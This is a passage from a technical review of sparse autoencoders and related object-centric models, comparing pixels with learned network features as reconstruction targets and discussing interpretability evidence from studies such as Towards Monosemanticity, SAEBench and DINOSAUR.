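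Addition doesn't work well because real images seldom match a filter perfectly. If the movement is present and each filter gives half its maximum response, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the first frame matches its filter perfectly and the second doesn't match at all, the sum is 1 + 0 = 1, although the movement is absent. Multiplication separates the cases, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 1 × 0 = 0.

Konda and colleagues built this multiplication into two models, a synchrony autoencoder and a version of K-means, which assigns each clip to its best-matching pattern. For longer clips, they add the filter responses from all the frames and square the total. This has much the same effect because the square contains the product of every pair of responses.

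Independent subspace analysis, which Quoc Le and three co-authors applied to video in 2011, also relies on squares. It puts filters into small groups and gives each group one output, the square root of the sum of their squared responses. Suppose a group has two striped filters that differ only by a quarter of a cycle. As a matching pattern of stripes drifts past, their responses rise and fall like cos φ and sin φ, but the group's output stays at 1 because cos²φ + sin²φ = 1. The output therefore indicates that the stripes are present, but not where they are in their cycle.

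Konda and colleagues compared their own models with published results on Hollywood2, a collection of video clips with twelve classes of activity. The score is mean average precision, where 100 is perfect.

| Method | Score on Hollywood2 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary K-means | 42.1 |
| Standard autoencoder | 42.7 |
| Synchrony K-means | 50.5 |
| Synchrony autoencoder | 51.8 |
| Independent subspace analysis | 53.3 |

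Independent subspace analysis also led slightly on two easier collections. It reached 93.9% accuracy on KTH, which has six actions, and 86.5% on UCF Sports, which has ten, while the synchrony autoencoder reached 93.5% and 86.0%. Squaring alone does not ensure good results, however, since a covariance autoencoder that also pools squared responses scored only 43.3 on Hollywood2.

All the methods that Konda and colleagues trained for this comparison learned from whitened pixels, in blocks of ten frames. The nine-point gap between the two autoencoders is therefore evidence about the models, not the target. A TopK SAE also computes weighted sums before it selects its active units, so it may well have the same trouble with raw video, in which case the pixel target would not account for all of its problems. However, the standard autoencoder in this test was not a TopK SAE, and its regulariser penalised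 codes that changed sharply with small changes in the input.

These scores also do not measure interpretability. Konda and colleagues grouped the models' outputs into 3,000 "words" and trained a classifier on how often each word occurred in a video, so a method could score well even if no single unit had a clear meaning. The synchrony autoencoder's units are in one way harder to interpret than ordinary units, because its decoder reconstructs one frame of a pair by multiplying the code by the filter responses to the other frame. What a unit adds to the reconstruction therefore depends on that other frame.

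The learned filters were not very specific to their training data. When Konda and colleagues trained the synchrony autoencoder on Hollywood2 and used it on KTH, accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 92.7%. This makes the filters useful as general-purpose motion detectors, but inspecting them may reveal little about what distinguishes one collection of videos from another.

### A unit for faces

Sparse autoencoders trained on pixels can learn more than edges. The best example is in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), in which Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with a billion parameters on whitened 200-by-200-pixel frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. The images had no labels, but the network developed units selective for faces, cat faces and human bodies.

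The network has three stages of three layers each. The first layer of a stage applies filters, each connected to a small region of the layer below. These local connections made it practical to divide the network among many machines. The second layer pools neighbouring filters by taking the square root of the sum of their squared outputs, as in independent subspace analysis. The third layer normalises local contrast, so that a faint pattern and a strong one produce more similar outputs.

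Each stage has the loss

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

where x is the stage's input, W₁ᵀx is the list of filter outputs, W₂ is the decoder, and ε is a constant. Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)² adds up the squared filter outputs in pool j. The second term therefore penalises active pools. Two filters with outputs of 1 cost about √2 ≈ 1.41 if they are in the same pool and 2 if they are in different ones, which encourages the network to put filters that are active together into the same pool.

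The reconstruction uses the filter outputs from before pooling, so the pooled units don't have to reconstruct anything. This avoids the limit on a single atom for a moving object, because the filters can stay tied to particular places while the pooled units respond to a pattern in any of several places.

Pooling can combine filters that each respond to a shape in one position into a unit that detects it in any position. In the ring of eight pixels from the previous section, suppose there are eight filters, one for shape A (two neighbouring pixels) in each position. An image of A overlaps by 2 with the matching filter and by 1 with the filter on either side, so the pool's output is √(4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 2.45 wherever A appears. Shape B, which has a gap between its two pixels, overlaps by 1 with four filters, so the output is √4 = 2. A threshold between 2 and 2.45 therefore lets the pooled unit distinguish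 A from B in any position.

To find a face unit, Le and colleagues used 37,000 test images, 13,026 of faces and the rest of random objects. For each unit, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and recorded the highest accuracy in separating faces from other images. They reported the most accurate unit in the network. The table also gives their results for several alternatives.

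| Method | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit with random weights | 67.0% |
| Best unit in a six-layer autoencoder of the usual kind | 70.9% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best unit after training without face images | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as filters | 74.0% |
| Best unit without contrast normalisation | 78.5% |
| Best unit in the full network | 81.7% |

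Depth helped, since the best unit in the first layer scored more than ten points lower, but it was not enough by itself. The ordinary autoencoder scored 72.3% with three layers and slightly less with six. Contrast normalisation added about three points. Le and colleagues give no result for the network without pooling, so pooling's separate contribution is unknown. The unit's score fell to 72.5% when they removed images with faces from the training set, which is good evidence that it learned about faces from the data.

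Luck probably explains little of the face detector's 81.7% accuracy, even though it was the best result from a search over many units and thresholds, because the same search on a network with random weights reached only 67.0%. A bigger problem is that the unit is far from a clean match with one concept. It made about 6,800 mistakes, and if they were all missed faces, it would have missed half the faces in the test. The best cat and body units were less accurate, at about 75% and 77%.

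Le and colleagues also tested the face unit on ten pictures of faces that they shifted and resized, and on ten sequences of turning heads. They found that its average response was robust to shifting, resizing and turning. These tests are small, but they show a kind of invariance that no single pixel atom could have.

The paper presents three such units, one for each concept tested. It doesn't report what proportion of the other units had a meaning that people could name, so the result shows that such units can arise without labels but gives little evidence of how readable the whole network is.

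It is also only a partial success for pixels as a target. Le and colleagues trained all three stages together on the sum of their losses, with each stage's output serving as the next stage's input. If x in the loss is the input to each stage, as it appears to be, only the first stage reconstructs pixels. The second and third reconstruct pooled, normalised features from the stage below. Unlike the features of a frozen backbone, these features changed during training, but they were still learned.

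The face unit also has no atom to look at directly. To see what the unit responded to most, Le and colleagues had to collect the test images that activated it most strongly and use numerical optimisation to construct an image that maximised its activation.

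## Units learned from a network's internal features, and whether they describe the network or its data

Unlike the upper stages of Le and colleagues' face network, most SAEs today reconstruct the activations of an already trained network. Researchers have used them to find units for concepts well beyond edges and line segments, such as Arabic script, pictures of Brazil and car crashes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) unit that responds to Arabic script may reflect something the network learned, or only the fact that Arabic characters tend to occur together in text. SAEs trained on networks with random weights can get interpretability scores close to those for trained networks, so a good score does not show that a unit reflects something the network learned.

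### From stored activations to tested units

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the frozen backbone on a large dataset.
2. Store its activations at one layer. A language model produces one vector per *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word, and many image networks produce one per patch.
3. Train an SAE to reconstruct the stored vectors.
4. Collect examples that activate a unit, and describe what they have in common.
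5. Change the unit's activation, run the rest of the backbone, and see whether its output changes as the description predicts.

The intervention in the last step needs some care because the reconstruction is never perfect. If researchers simply fed the altered reconstruction to the backbone, they would also discard everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, therefore record the reconstruction error beforehand and add it back afterwards. If a unit with atom d goes from activation z to z′, the backbone receives

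x′ = x + (z′ − z)d

and nothing changes except that unit's contribution. In the first section's example, x was (3, 4.5) and the active unit had the value 5.4 and the atom (0.6, 0.8). Halving the unit to 2.7 gives x′ = (3, 4.5) − 2.7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.38, 2.34).

However, the error may contain part of the concept. If an SAE has captured only some of what the backbone encodes about sand, setting its "sand" unit to zero leaves the rest in place. A weak effect therefore does not prove that the unit's description is wrong.

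### Arabic script in a small language model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this procedure to a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 units on 8 billion activation vectors.

Bricken and colleagues focused on an SAE with 4,096 units. During training, they looked for units that had stopped activating and reset them to match vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 units never activated on 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million. The interpretability results below exclude both groups, which make up about 11% of the units.

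One unit responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active. That share is 25% when the unit is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5, so anyone who looked only at its top-activating examples would think the unit was more specific to Arabic script than it is.

The unit also misses some Arabic. In one sample it did not activate on five instances of "al-", the Arabic for "the", and a different Arabic unit was active instead. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for SAEs, describes a more troublesome gap called *feature absorption*. Suppose an SAE has one unit for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use fewer active units by including the S information in the "short" unit and leaving the other inactive. An accurate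 description of the "starts with S" unit would then need a list of arbitrary exceptions. The sparsity rule creates this incentive, so changing the reconstruction target would probably not remove it.

Bricken and colleagues checked that the Arabic unit was not a neuron they had overlooked. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. Setting the unit to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and when they held units at high values, the model generated text that fitted the units' descriptions.

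A second language model was trained from a different random start, and its SAE had a unit whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the first model's Arabic unit. The unit is therefore probably not an accident of one training run. But both models learned from the same dataset, so the agreement could come from the data as easily as from the way such models work.

The Arabic unit was an easy case because a computer can recognise the script from its characters. To see how interpretable the other units were, one author scored 412 activation ranges from 162 units and neurons without knowing which were which. The scoring covered both weak and strong activations and took account of the effect on the model's predictions. The median score was 12 for units and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and a 0 meant that the scorer could not form a hypothesis.

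Units also scored significantly higher than neurons in automated interpretability tests using Anthropic's Claude. When Claude used its descriptions to judge which tokens a unit or neuron made more likely to come next, it was right 74% of the time for units and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is strong evidence that SAE units are easier to interpret than neurons, at least in a very small model, although the only scorer was also an author, so the result may not hold for other readers. It is weaker evidence that SAEs should reconstruct learned features rather than raw inputs, because testing that would require a comparison with an SAE trained on something like word counts from the same text.

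### Brazil and car crashes in image networks

Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 units on patch activations from two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, and DINOv2 from images alone. To find units for something in a picture, Stevens and colleagues select the relevant patches, add up their sparse codes and take the most active units. They then look up the photographs that activate those units most.

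One CLIP unit was active on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another was active on car accidents, plane crashes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal. The images in each group have few pixels in common, so no single atom learned from pixels could represent the concept.

The unit in DINOv2's SAE that most closely matched the Brazil unit also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. The closest match to the crash unit was unreliable too. Stevens and colleagues conclude that captions taught CLIP cultural and abstract concepts that DINOv2 lacks.

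That explanation is plausible, although the two networks also learned from different collections of images. A missing unit is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, because a larger SAE can find information that a smaller one misses, as Leask and colleagues showed. Still, when SAE units are used to describe a collection of photographs, the choice of backbone can determine whether there is a unit for "Brazil" at all.

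Hand-picked units show that an SAE can learn such concepts without being given labels, but not that most of its dictionary is like this. Stevens and colleagues found further support by intervening on units. When they altered units for a bird's markings, the species a classifier predicted changed as expected. In a task that labels every part of an image, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" while preserving the rest of the scene.

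### The costs of a backbone

An atom in feature space can't be viewed as an image, as a pixel atom can. In a language model, it can be partly interpreted by its effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues multiplied an atom by the output weights of their one-layer model to estimate which tokens it made more likely. For a unit that was active on DNA sequences, these were combinations such as AGT and GCC. The estimate is less reliable in larger models, which have more layers between the atom and the output.

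For images, researchers can train a separate generative network to turn features back into pictures, then compare the pictures it generates before and after adding the unit's atom. But the generator also draws on what it has learned about realistic images, so if a unit represents a beak, the generator may add a whole bird. Stevens and colleagues warn that synthetic pictures can be unrealistic or misleading, and use real photographs instead. Photographs can also mislead, because they may share several things when the unit responds to only one of them.

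The meaning of the units also depends on the layer. Heap and colleagues give examples from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. A unit at layer 0 was active on the letters "Kre" in names such as Kreep and Kreber. A unit at layer 20 was active on surnames such as Dunham and Jolie, which start with different letters. Finding units for spelling would therefore require a different layer than finding units for people.

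Finally, SAEs leave part of the activation unexplained. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with their SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. Their largest SAE preserved 94.5%, but it had 32 times as many units to interpret. Extra units can also represent variants of the same feature. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred units responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, much as Lewicki and Olshausen's larger dictionary had more copies of the same kind of edge.

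The variance that an SAE leaves unexplained may contain most of the concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real data. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

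When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three SAEs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200), although those three still explained about 67% of the variance. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the network's own concepts, because the three failed even with the right number of units and the right sparsity, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. The artificial features were also independent of each other, unlike most concepts in text or images.

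### Units from networks with random weights

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that an activation reflects both the data and what the network does to it. Even a network that has learned nothing may pass on enough of the data's structure for a sparse autoencoder to find interpretable units.

A single random layer shows how. Suppose an input is the sum of a few directions with different strengths:

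x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂

If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = a₁(Wd₁) + a₂(Wd₂)

The directions are new, but there are still only two, and their strengths are the same. An SAE could therefore learn Wd₁ and Wd₂ as atoms, and its units would have the same meanings as before. If d₁ stood for the word "tasks", the unit for Wd₁ would too. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which complicate this argument but don't necessarily invalidate it.

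To test whether an SAE's units describe the network or only its data, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their language model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its units responded to a single token, such as "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical documents, and Bricken and colleagues could not make much sense of them. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than that of the tokens alone.

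Heap and colleagues ran a broader test on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their TopK SAEs kept 32 active units per token. They scored 100 units from each SAE by giving the language model Llama 3.1 70B a description of each unit and passages with some tokens marked, then asking it to judge whether the marks showed where the unit was active. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect judgment would score 1.

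| Version of the network | What was different | Average score in Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Well above chance |
| Before training | The original starting weights | Overlapped with the trained network |
| Random weights, original token vectors | New random values for everything except the vectors that represent tokens | Overlapped with the trained network |
| Random weights throughout | New random values for the token vectors too | Overlapped with the trained network |
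| Noise control | Trained weights, but a new random vector each time a token appeared | Near chance |

Sixteen randomly chosen units from the trained network scored between 0.63 and 0.99, while four from the early layers of the noise control scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

For this kind of test, a consistent vector for each token appears to matter more than training does. The scores collapse in the noise control, which keeps everything the network learned but removes any link between a token and its vector. They do not collapse for the random networks, which have learned little or nothing but always start from the same vector for a given token.

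In the smallest models, random networks scored lower than trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' result with a one-layer model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with ten times as much training data for the SAEs and found similar behavior.

### What the scores leave out

Most of the units that Heap and colleagues display from random networks are little more than word detectors. One was active on "Stark" in Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and another on "Pul" in Pulitzer and pulverizer. Such a unit's activity may be easy to predict from a description, but the unit groups words by spelling rather than meaning.

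To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each unit's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained network, the spread increased in later layers. In the random networks, it tended to be lower, and units did not become more complex with depth. Random-network units that responded to many different tokens also tended to score poorly. Some units in the trained network had both a wide spread and a good score, such as the surname unit, which scored 0.90.

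So training does seem to add something that the average score obscures. But a wide spread is only a rough sign of abstraction, since the noise control's meaningless units had one too. It is informative only together with a good description.

The descriptions can be wrong and still score well. Llama described the "Kre" unit as responding to words that start with "Re", often with a sense of repetition or return. The names Kreep and Kreber have nothing to do with repetition, but the description scored 0.96, presumably because it was close enough to pick out the marked letters. Heap and colleagues also trained a deliberately small SAE on Pythia-1B that reconstructed the activations much worse, and its interpretability scores were similar.

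Random networks may even create sparse structure that the data lacks. Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial input through a random two-layer network, either sums of a few known features or Gaussian noise. SAEs could represent the original sums with far fewer active units than they needed for the original noise, but most of that difference disappeared once the inputs had passed through the network. A sparse and accurate reconstruction therefore does not prove that the data contained a sparse set of concepts. Heap and colleagues leave open whether their results with real text reflect structure that the random network preserved or structure that it created.

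These findings may not apply equally to images. Text is already divided into tokens, many of which are concepts people have words for, while a single pixel means almost nothing. Heap and colleagues point to earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not appear as a sparse signal in the raw data. Photographs may well be closer to chess than to text in this respect, but testing this would require comparing SAEs on trained and random image networks.

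SAEBench gives a more favorable result for the trained network. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B before and after the model itself was trained, and the SAEs for the trained model generally scored significantly higher. Their tests cover more than how well units can be described. One, for example, measures how well a few units can identify a person's profession or the sentiment of a review. The scores measure different things, and an SAE that does well on one may do poorly on another.

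The exception was Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), but its result is weak evidence. TPP trains a simple classifier for each of several concepts, removes the units most relevant to one concept, and checks that only the matching classifier gets worse. Karvonen and colleagues note that the classifiers start from a much lower accuracy on the random network, so the changes are hard to compare. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* recommends against using TPP to evaluate SAEs, after TPP failed several checks at its standard settings.

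Karvonen and colleagues also caution that they designed most of their tests to compare SAEs on the same network. A trained network may represent professions better than a random one, and its SAE would then score higher even if both SAEs worked equally well. This is a problem for judging SAEs, but much less of one for choosing a backbone to describe data, where what matters is whether the network and SAE together give useful units. On this evidence, a trained network is the better choice.

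The "Stark" unit shows why the comparison matters. It is a perfectly accurate description of the text, but an ordinary word search would do the same job. A backbone is worth using only if it provides units that the raw input does not already offer. When the goal is instead to explain the network, a readable unit that was there before training cannot be evidence of what the network learned.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

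Heap and colleagues randomised the backbone and trained the whole SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead uses a trained backbone, mainly Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, and prevents parts of the SAE from learning. Its SAEs have 73,728 units. In the *frozen-decoder* version, every atom keeps its random starting direction. In the *frozen-encoder* version, the patterns that activate each unit stay random, and training can adjust only the activation threshold and the atoms. In the *soft-frozen* version, the decoder can learn, but each atom must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

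The table gives explained variance for JumpReLU SAEs with about 160 active units, and editing scores for BatchTopK SAEs at several sparsity levels.

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The editing score comes from a test called RAVEL. Researchers copy selected unit values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and see what the language model then writes. A clean edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

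An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on making the change and about 1 on preservation, for an average of about 0.5. When scores are measured from that baseline, the frozen decoder and encoder are proportionally much further behind the fully trained SAE than they are in the raw scores.

Only the soft-frozen SAE comes close to the fully trained SAE on all the tests, with an average description accuracy of 0.88 compared with 0.90. But its atoms can still learn a lot while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting directions. An atom can combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, which gives it an overlap of 0.6 with the new direction. Gemma's activations here have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02. A soft-frozen atom can therefore overlap with a useful direction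 about 30 times as much as a random atom typically would, so it would be misleading to call such a dictionary random.

The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and some of their results are still close to those of the fully trained SAE. Using only the most relevant unit for each concept, the frozen-decoder SAE identified concepts such as professions and news topics with 70% accuracy, the same as the fully trained one. The frozen-encoder SAE reached 65%, and about 30% of its units had a description accuracy above 0.7. With tens of thousands of units, some will match a given concept by chance, so picking the best match can make a dictionary look more organised than it is.

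A unit with a random atom is still useful for describing data, as long as it reliably picks out a topic such as news about sport. Explaining the network requires more, because the atom is supposed to be a direction that the network itself uses. A random atom can't support that claim, however good the unit's description is.

*Sanity Checks* presents these findings as criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs. The findings suggest that a comparison of pixels with learned features should at least include an SAE with frozen parts for each target. Otherwise, a high score for one target may be due to the size of the dictionary.

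### Why interventions test more than descriptions

Interventions can detect units that people can interpret but the network never uses. Bricken and colleagues point out that their SAE received no information about the layers after the MLP. Setting the Arabic unit to zero made Arabic text harder to predict, and that effect therefore had to come from the network as well as the data.

A random language model has no comparable behavior to test. Heap and colleagues note that its predictions are very poor whether it uses the original activations or the SAE's reconstruction. Interventions are therefore a useful but incomplete reply to the random-network objection, since an SAE with restricted atoms can do as well as a fully trained one on editing scores.

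Part of the reason may be that RAVEL chooses which units to copy by training on the task. A combination of units could then produce the right change even if no single unit represents a country. We learn more about what a unit represents by intervening on it alone, as with the Arabic unit. Such interventions would be more convincing with a control that moves the activations equally far in a random direction, since a large enough change in almost any direction could disturb the output.

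A failed intervention need not be a problem when the goal is to describe data. A unit may correctly identify photographs of Brazil even if the backbone does not use that information to produce its output.

The two purposes can call for different encoders. Bricken and colleagues preferred an SAE to more powerful dictionary learning methods partly because those methods might recover features that the network cannot access, which would make an explanation of the network misleading. But a more powerful encoder could help someone who only wants to know what is in the data.

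## Experiments in which only the target changes

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains the same SAE on the pixels and on the learned features of the same images, then compares the units. The edge units from pixels and the "Brazil" unit from features come from studies with different data, dictionary sizes and encoders, so the target may not be the only reason the units differ.

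Researchers have run closer comparisons on other kinds of models. In the most relevant, replacing pixels with learned features as the reconstruction target made a network much better at separating the objects in a picture. But these models have no sparse code, and the experiments mostly measured mask quality or accuracy, not whether people could interpret individual units.

### Slots for objects

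*Slot attention* divides an image among a small number of vectors called slots. The slots start as random vectors and compete for parts of the image over several rounds. A decoder then turns each slot into a partial reconstruction ŷₖ and a mask mₖ, which gives the slot's share of each location. The full reconstruction is

y = Σₖ mₖŷₖ

and training reduces its squared error. The model receives no information about where objects are. Researchers check afterwards whether each mask covers one.

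The target affects which parts of the image are cheapest to put in the same slot. Suppose a cow covers two patches, one black and one white, and a fence covers two more, also black and white. If each of two slots can give its patches only one value, the best grouping in pixels puts the black patches in one slot and the white patches in the other, with no error. If the target is features that are (1, 0) for cow and (0, 1) for fence, the best grouping is by object. (Real slots can vary their output by position, so they can also reconstruct pixels well by each taking a block of the image.)

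Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* with DINOSAUR, a model that reconstructs DINO's patch features instead of pixels. Two of their datasets, MOVi-C and MOVi-E, contain artificial scenes made from about 1,000 scanned objects, with 3 to 10 objects per scene in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E.

The table gives two scores, both out of 100. FG-ARI ignores the background and measures how well the masks separate the objects from one another. Mean best overlap (mBO) measures how closely the masks fit the objects. If a mask covers 60 of an object's 100 pixels and 20 pixels outside it, the overlap is 60/120, or 50%.

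| Method | Target | MOVi-C: FG-ARI | MOVi-C: mBO | MOVi-E: FG-ARI | MOVi-E: mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid of blocks | None | 43.8 | 27.5 | 45.4 | 24.3 |
| K-means clusters of DINO features | None | 48.9 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| Slot attention, ResNet encoder | Pixels | 43.8 | 26.2 | 45.0 | 24.0 |
| DINOSAUR, ResNet encoder | DINO features | 65.1 | 29.1 | 64.5 | 36.5 |
| DINOSAUR, frozen DINO encoder | DINO features | 67.2 | 38.6 | 64.7 | 34.1 |

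With pixels as the target, slot attention did no better than a grid that ignores the image. The two models with a ResNet, a common type of image network, are the closest to a controlled comparison, although their decoders cannot be identical because one outputs pixels and the other outputs features. With DINO features as the target, FG-ARI rose by about 20 points on both MOVi-C and MOVi-E. The fit of the masks improved by 12.5 points on MOVi-E but only 3 on MOVi-C.

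The reverse experiment, with a pretrained encoder and a pixel target, also suggests that the choice of target matters. Seitzer and colleagues gave slot attention a DINO encoder and trained it to reconstruct images. The masks came out as stripes whether they froze the encoder or kept training it, so good input features were not enough to produce useful masks when the model had to reconstruct pixels.

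### What slots have in common with units

An SAE unit has one atom and should mean the same thing in every image, while a slot might represent a dog in one photograph and a car in the next. A slot is also a dense vector, and its decoder is nonlinear. These results show that the features group pixels by object, which should help an SAE, but not that an SAE's units would have clear meanings.

Seitzer and colleagues came closer to measuring meaning in one test, where they trained simple predictors to identify an object's class and position from its slot. They used COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with 80 labelled object classes. Class accuracy was 25% higher for DINOSAUR than for slot attention trained on pixels. Predictions from DINOSAUR's slots were also about equally accurate for horizontal position and more accurate for vertical position, so in this case using features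 as the target did not make position harder to predict.

Features from a network trained to reconstruct pixels can also serve as targets. With the same ResNet encoder and decoder, DINOSAUR scored 40.9 for FG-ARI on COCO when it reconstructed DINO features and 37.7 when it reconstructed features from the pixel-trained MAE. Mask fit was almost equal, at 27.9 for DINO and 28.1 for MAE. When the task was to sort regions into 27 kinds of thing, MAE scored much lower than DINO, at 11.2 compared with 24.0, though in this test the encoder changed along with the target. Features can therefore be good for finding objects but poor for grouping them by kind, which an SAE unit for "dog" depends on.

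The decoder and the number of slots also affect the scores. For the same DINO features on MOVi-C, a simple decoder that handled each slot separately scored 66.0 for FG-ARI and 35.0 for mBO, while a more powerful one that reconstructed all the slots together scored 55.7 and 42.4. The more powerful decoder had a lower reconstruction error, but on COCO it tended to put related objects into one slot. Changing the number of slots from 24 to 11 raised DINOSAUR's FG-ARI on MOVi-E from 64.7 to 76.7 and the pixel model's from 45.0 to 52.6. If researchers changed the target and the number of slots together, they could easily attribute the result to the wrong one.

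Later work treats the target as a design choice. *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* (2025) defines it as the input, its features or a quantised version of those features. *QASA* (2026) lists changing the target as one of the four main ways researchers have extended slot attention.

### Targets for video

*Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2023) extended the approach to video with a model called VideoSAUR. On YouTube clips, VideoSAUR scored 39.5 on FG-ARI, compared with 24 for a fixed grid and 11.1 for SAVi, a slot model trained to reconstruct pixels. VideoSAUR also has a different encoder, decoder and loss from SAVi, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of the target.

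Their comparison of learned targets is better controlled. One target is the features of the current frame, and another is a table of where each patch is likely to go next. To make this table, they measure the cosine similarity between a patch's features and those of every patch in the next frame, then turn the similarities into probabilities. If three patches in the next frame have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the probabilities are about 79%, 21% and 0% at the setting that worked best. The model predicts these probabilities from its slots, which favors putting patches that move together into the same slot.

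| Target | MOVi-C: FG-ARI | MOVi-C: mBO | YouTube: FG-ARI | YouTube: mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current features | 40.2 | 23.5 | 35.4 | 26.7 |
| Current and next-frame features | 47.2 | 24.7 | 37.9 | 27.3 |
| Patch movement | 60.8 | 30.5 | 26.2 | 29.1 |
| Current features and patch movement | 60.7 | 30.3 | 39.5 | 29.1 |

On the artificial videos, predicting movement instead of current features raised FG-ARI by about 20 points, as much as DINOSAUR gained by replacing pixels with learned features. On YouTube clips, using the movement target alone lowered FG-ARI by 9 points, although the masks fitted slightly better. Results from comparing pixels with one learned target may therefore not apply to another, even if both learned targets come from the same backbone.

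A pretrained backbone has usually been trained on many images that the pixel model has not, so it may do better because of the extra data. To check for this, Zadaianchuk and colleagues also trained an MAE backbone on frames from MOVi-E alone and used it in VideoSAUR. FG-ARI on MOVi-E was 70.6, compared with 72.8 for an MAE trained on the much more varied photographs of ImageNet, though mBO fell from 27.1 to 23.3. Most of the benefit was thus available without outside images. The MAE had learned by reconstructing pixels, so everything in the feature target came from the pixels of the same dataset.

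### Targets that change during training

A frozen backbone may limit what a model can learn. In *Object-Centric Pretraining via Target Encoder Bootstrapping*, Đukić, Lebailly and Tuytelaars (2025) instead learned the target features along with the slots. Their model, OCEBO, takes its target from a second encoder whose weights are a moving average of the main encoder's weights.

Learning the target is risky because the easiest way to reduce the prediction error may be to make the target uninformative. *SIGMA* (2024) describes this problem for video networks. If training adjusts the target and the prediction together, both can become the same vector for every part of every video, which makes the error zero but leaves no information in the features. An SAE trained jointly with its backbone would have the same problem, since the backbone could make its features easier to reconstruct by removing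 information from them.

Đukić and colleagues reduced this risk by using only the patches that the target encoder could already match across two altered versions of each image. They kept a patch only if its features in one version were among the nearest neighbours of its features in the other. About 10% of patches passed at first, rising to about 70% later in training. Without the filter, the slots represented fixed regions of the image instead of objects, and FG-ARI on MOVi-E fell from 54.8 to 27.7.

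OCEBO, trained on 241,000 images, scored 66.8 on MOVi-E, while DINOSAUR, which used a backbone trained on 142 million images, scored 71.1. On EntitySeg, a collection of real photographs, OCEBO scored slightly higher than DINOSAUR (44.2 to 43.5), but its masks fit less well than DINOSAUR's on both datasets. Đukić and colleagues caution that the models are not directly comparable.

When the target came from a frozen DINO network trained only on COCO, the model assigned all the pixels to one slot, so a learned target doesn't always work. A target from the MAE trained on MOVi-E did work without outside data, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results differed.

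### Predicting hidden parts of images and videos

Masked prediction allows a simpler comparison. A network receives an image or video with part of it hidden and has to predict some description of the missing part. Researchers can change which description it predicts while keeping the network and the visible input the same.

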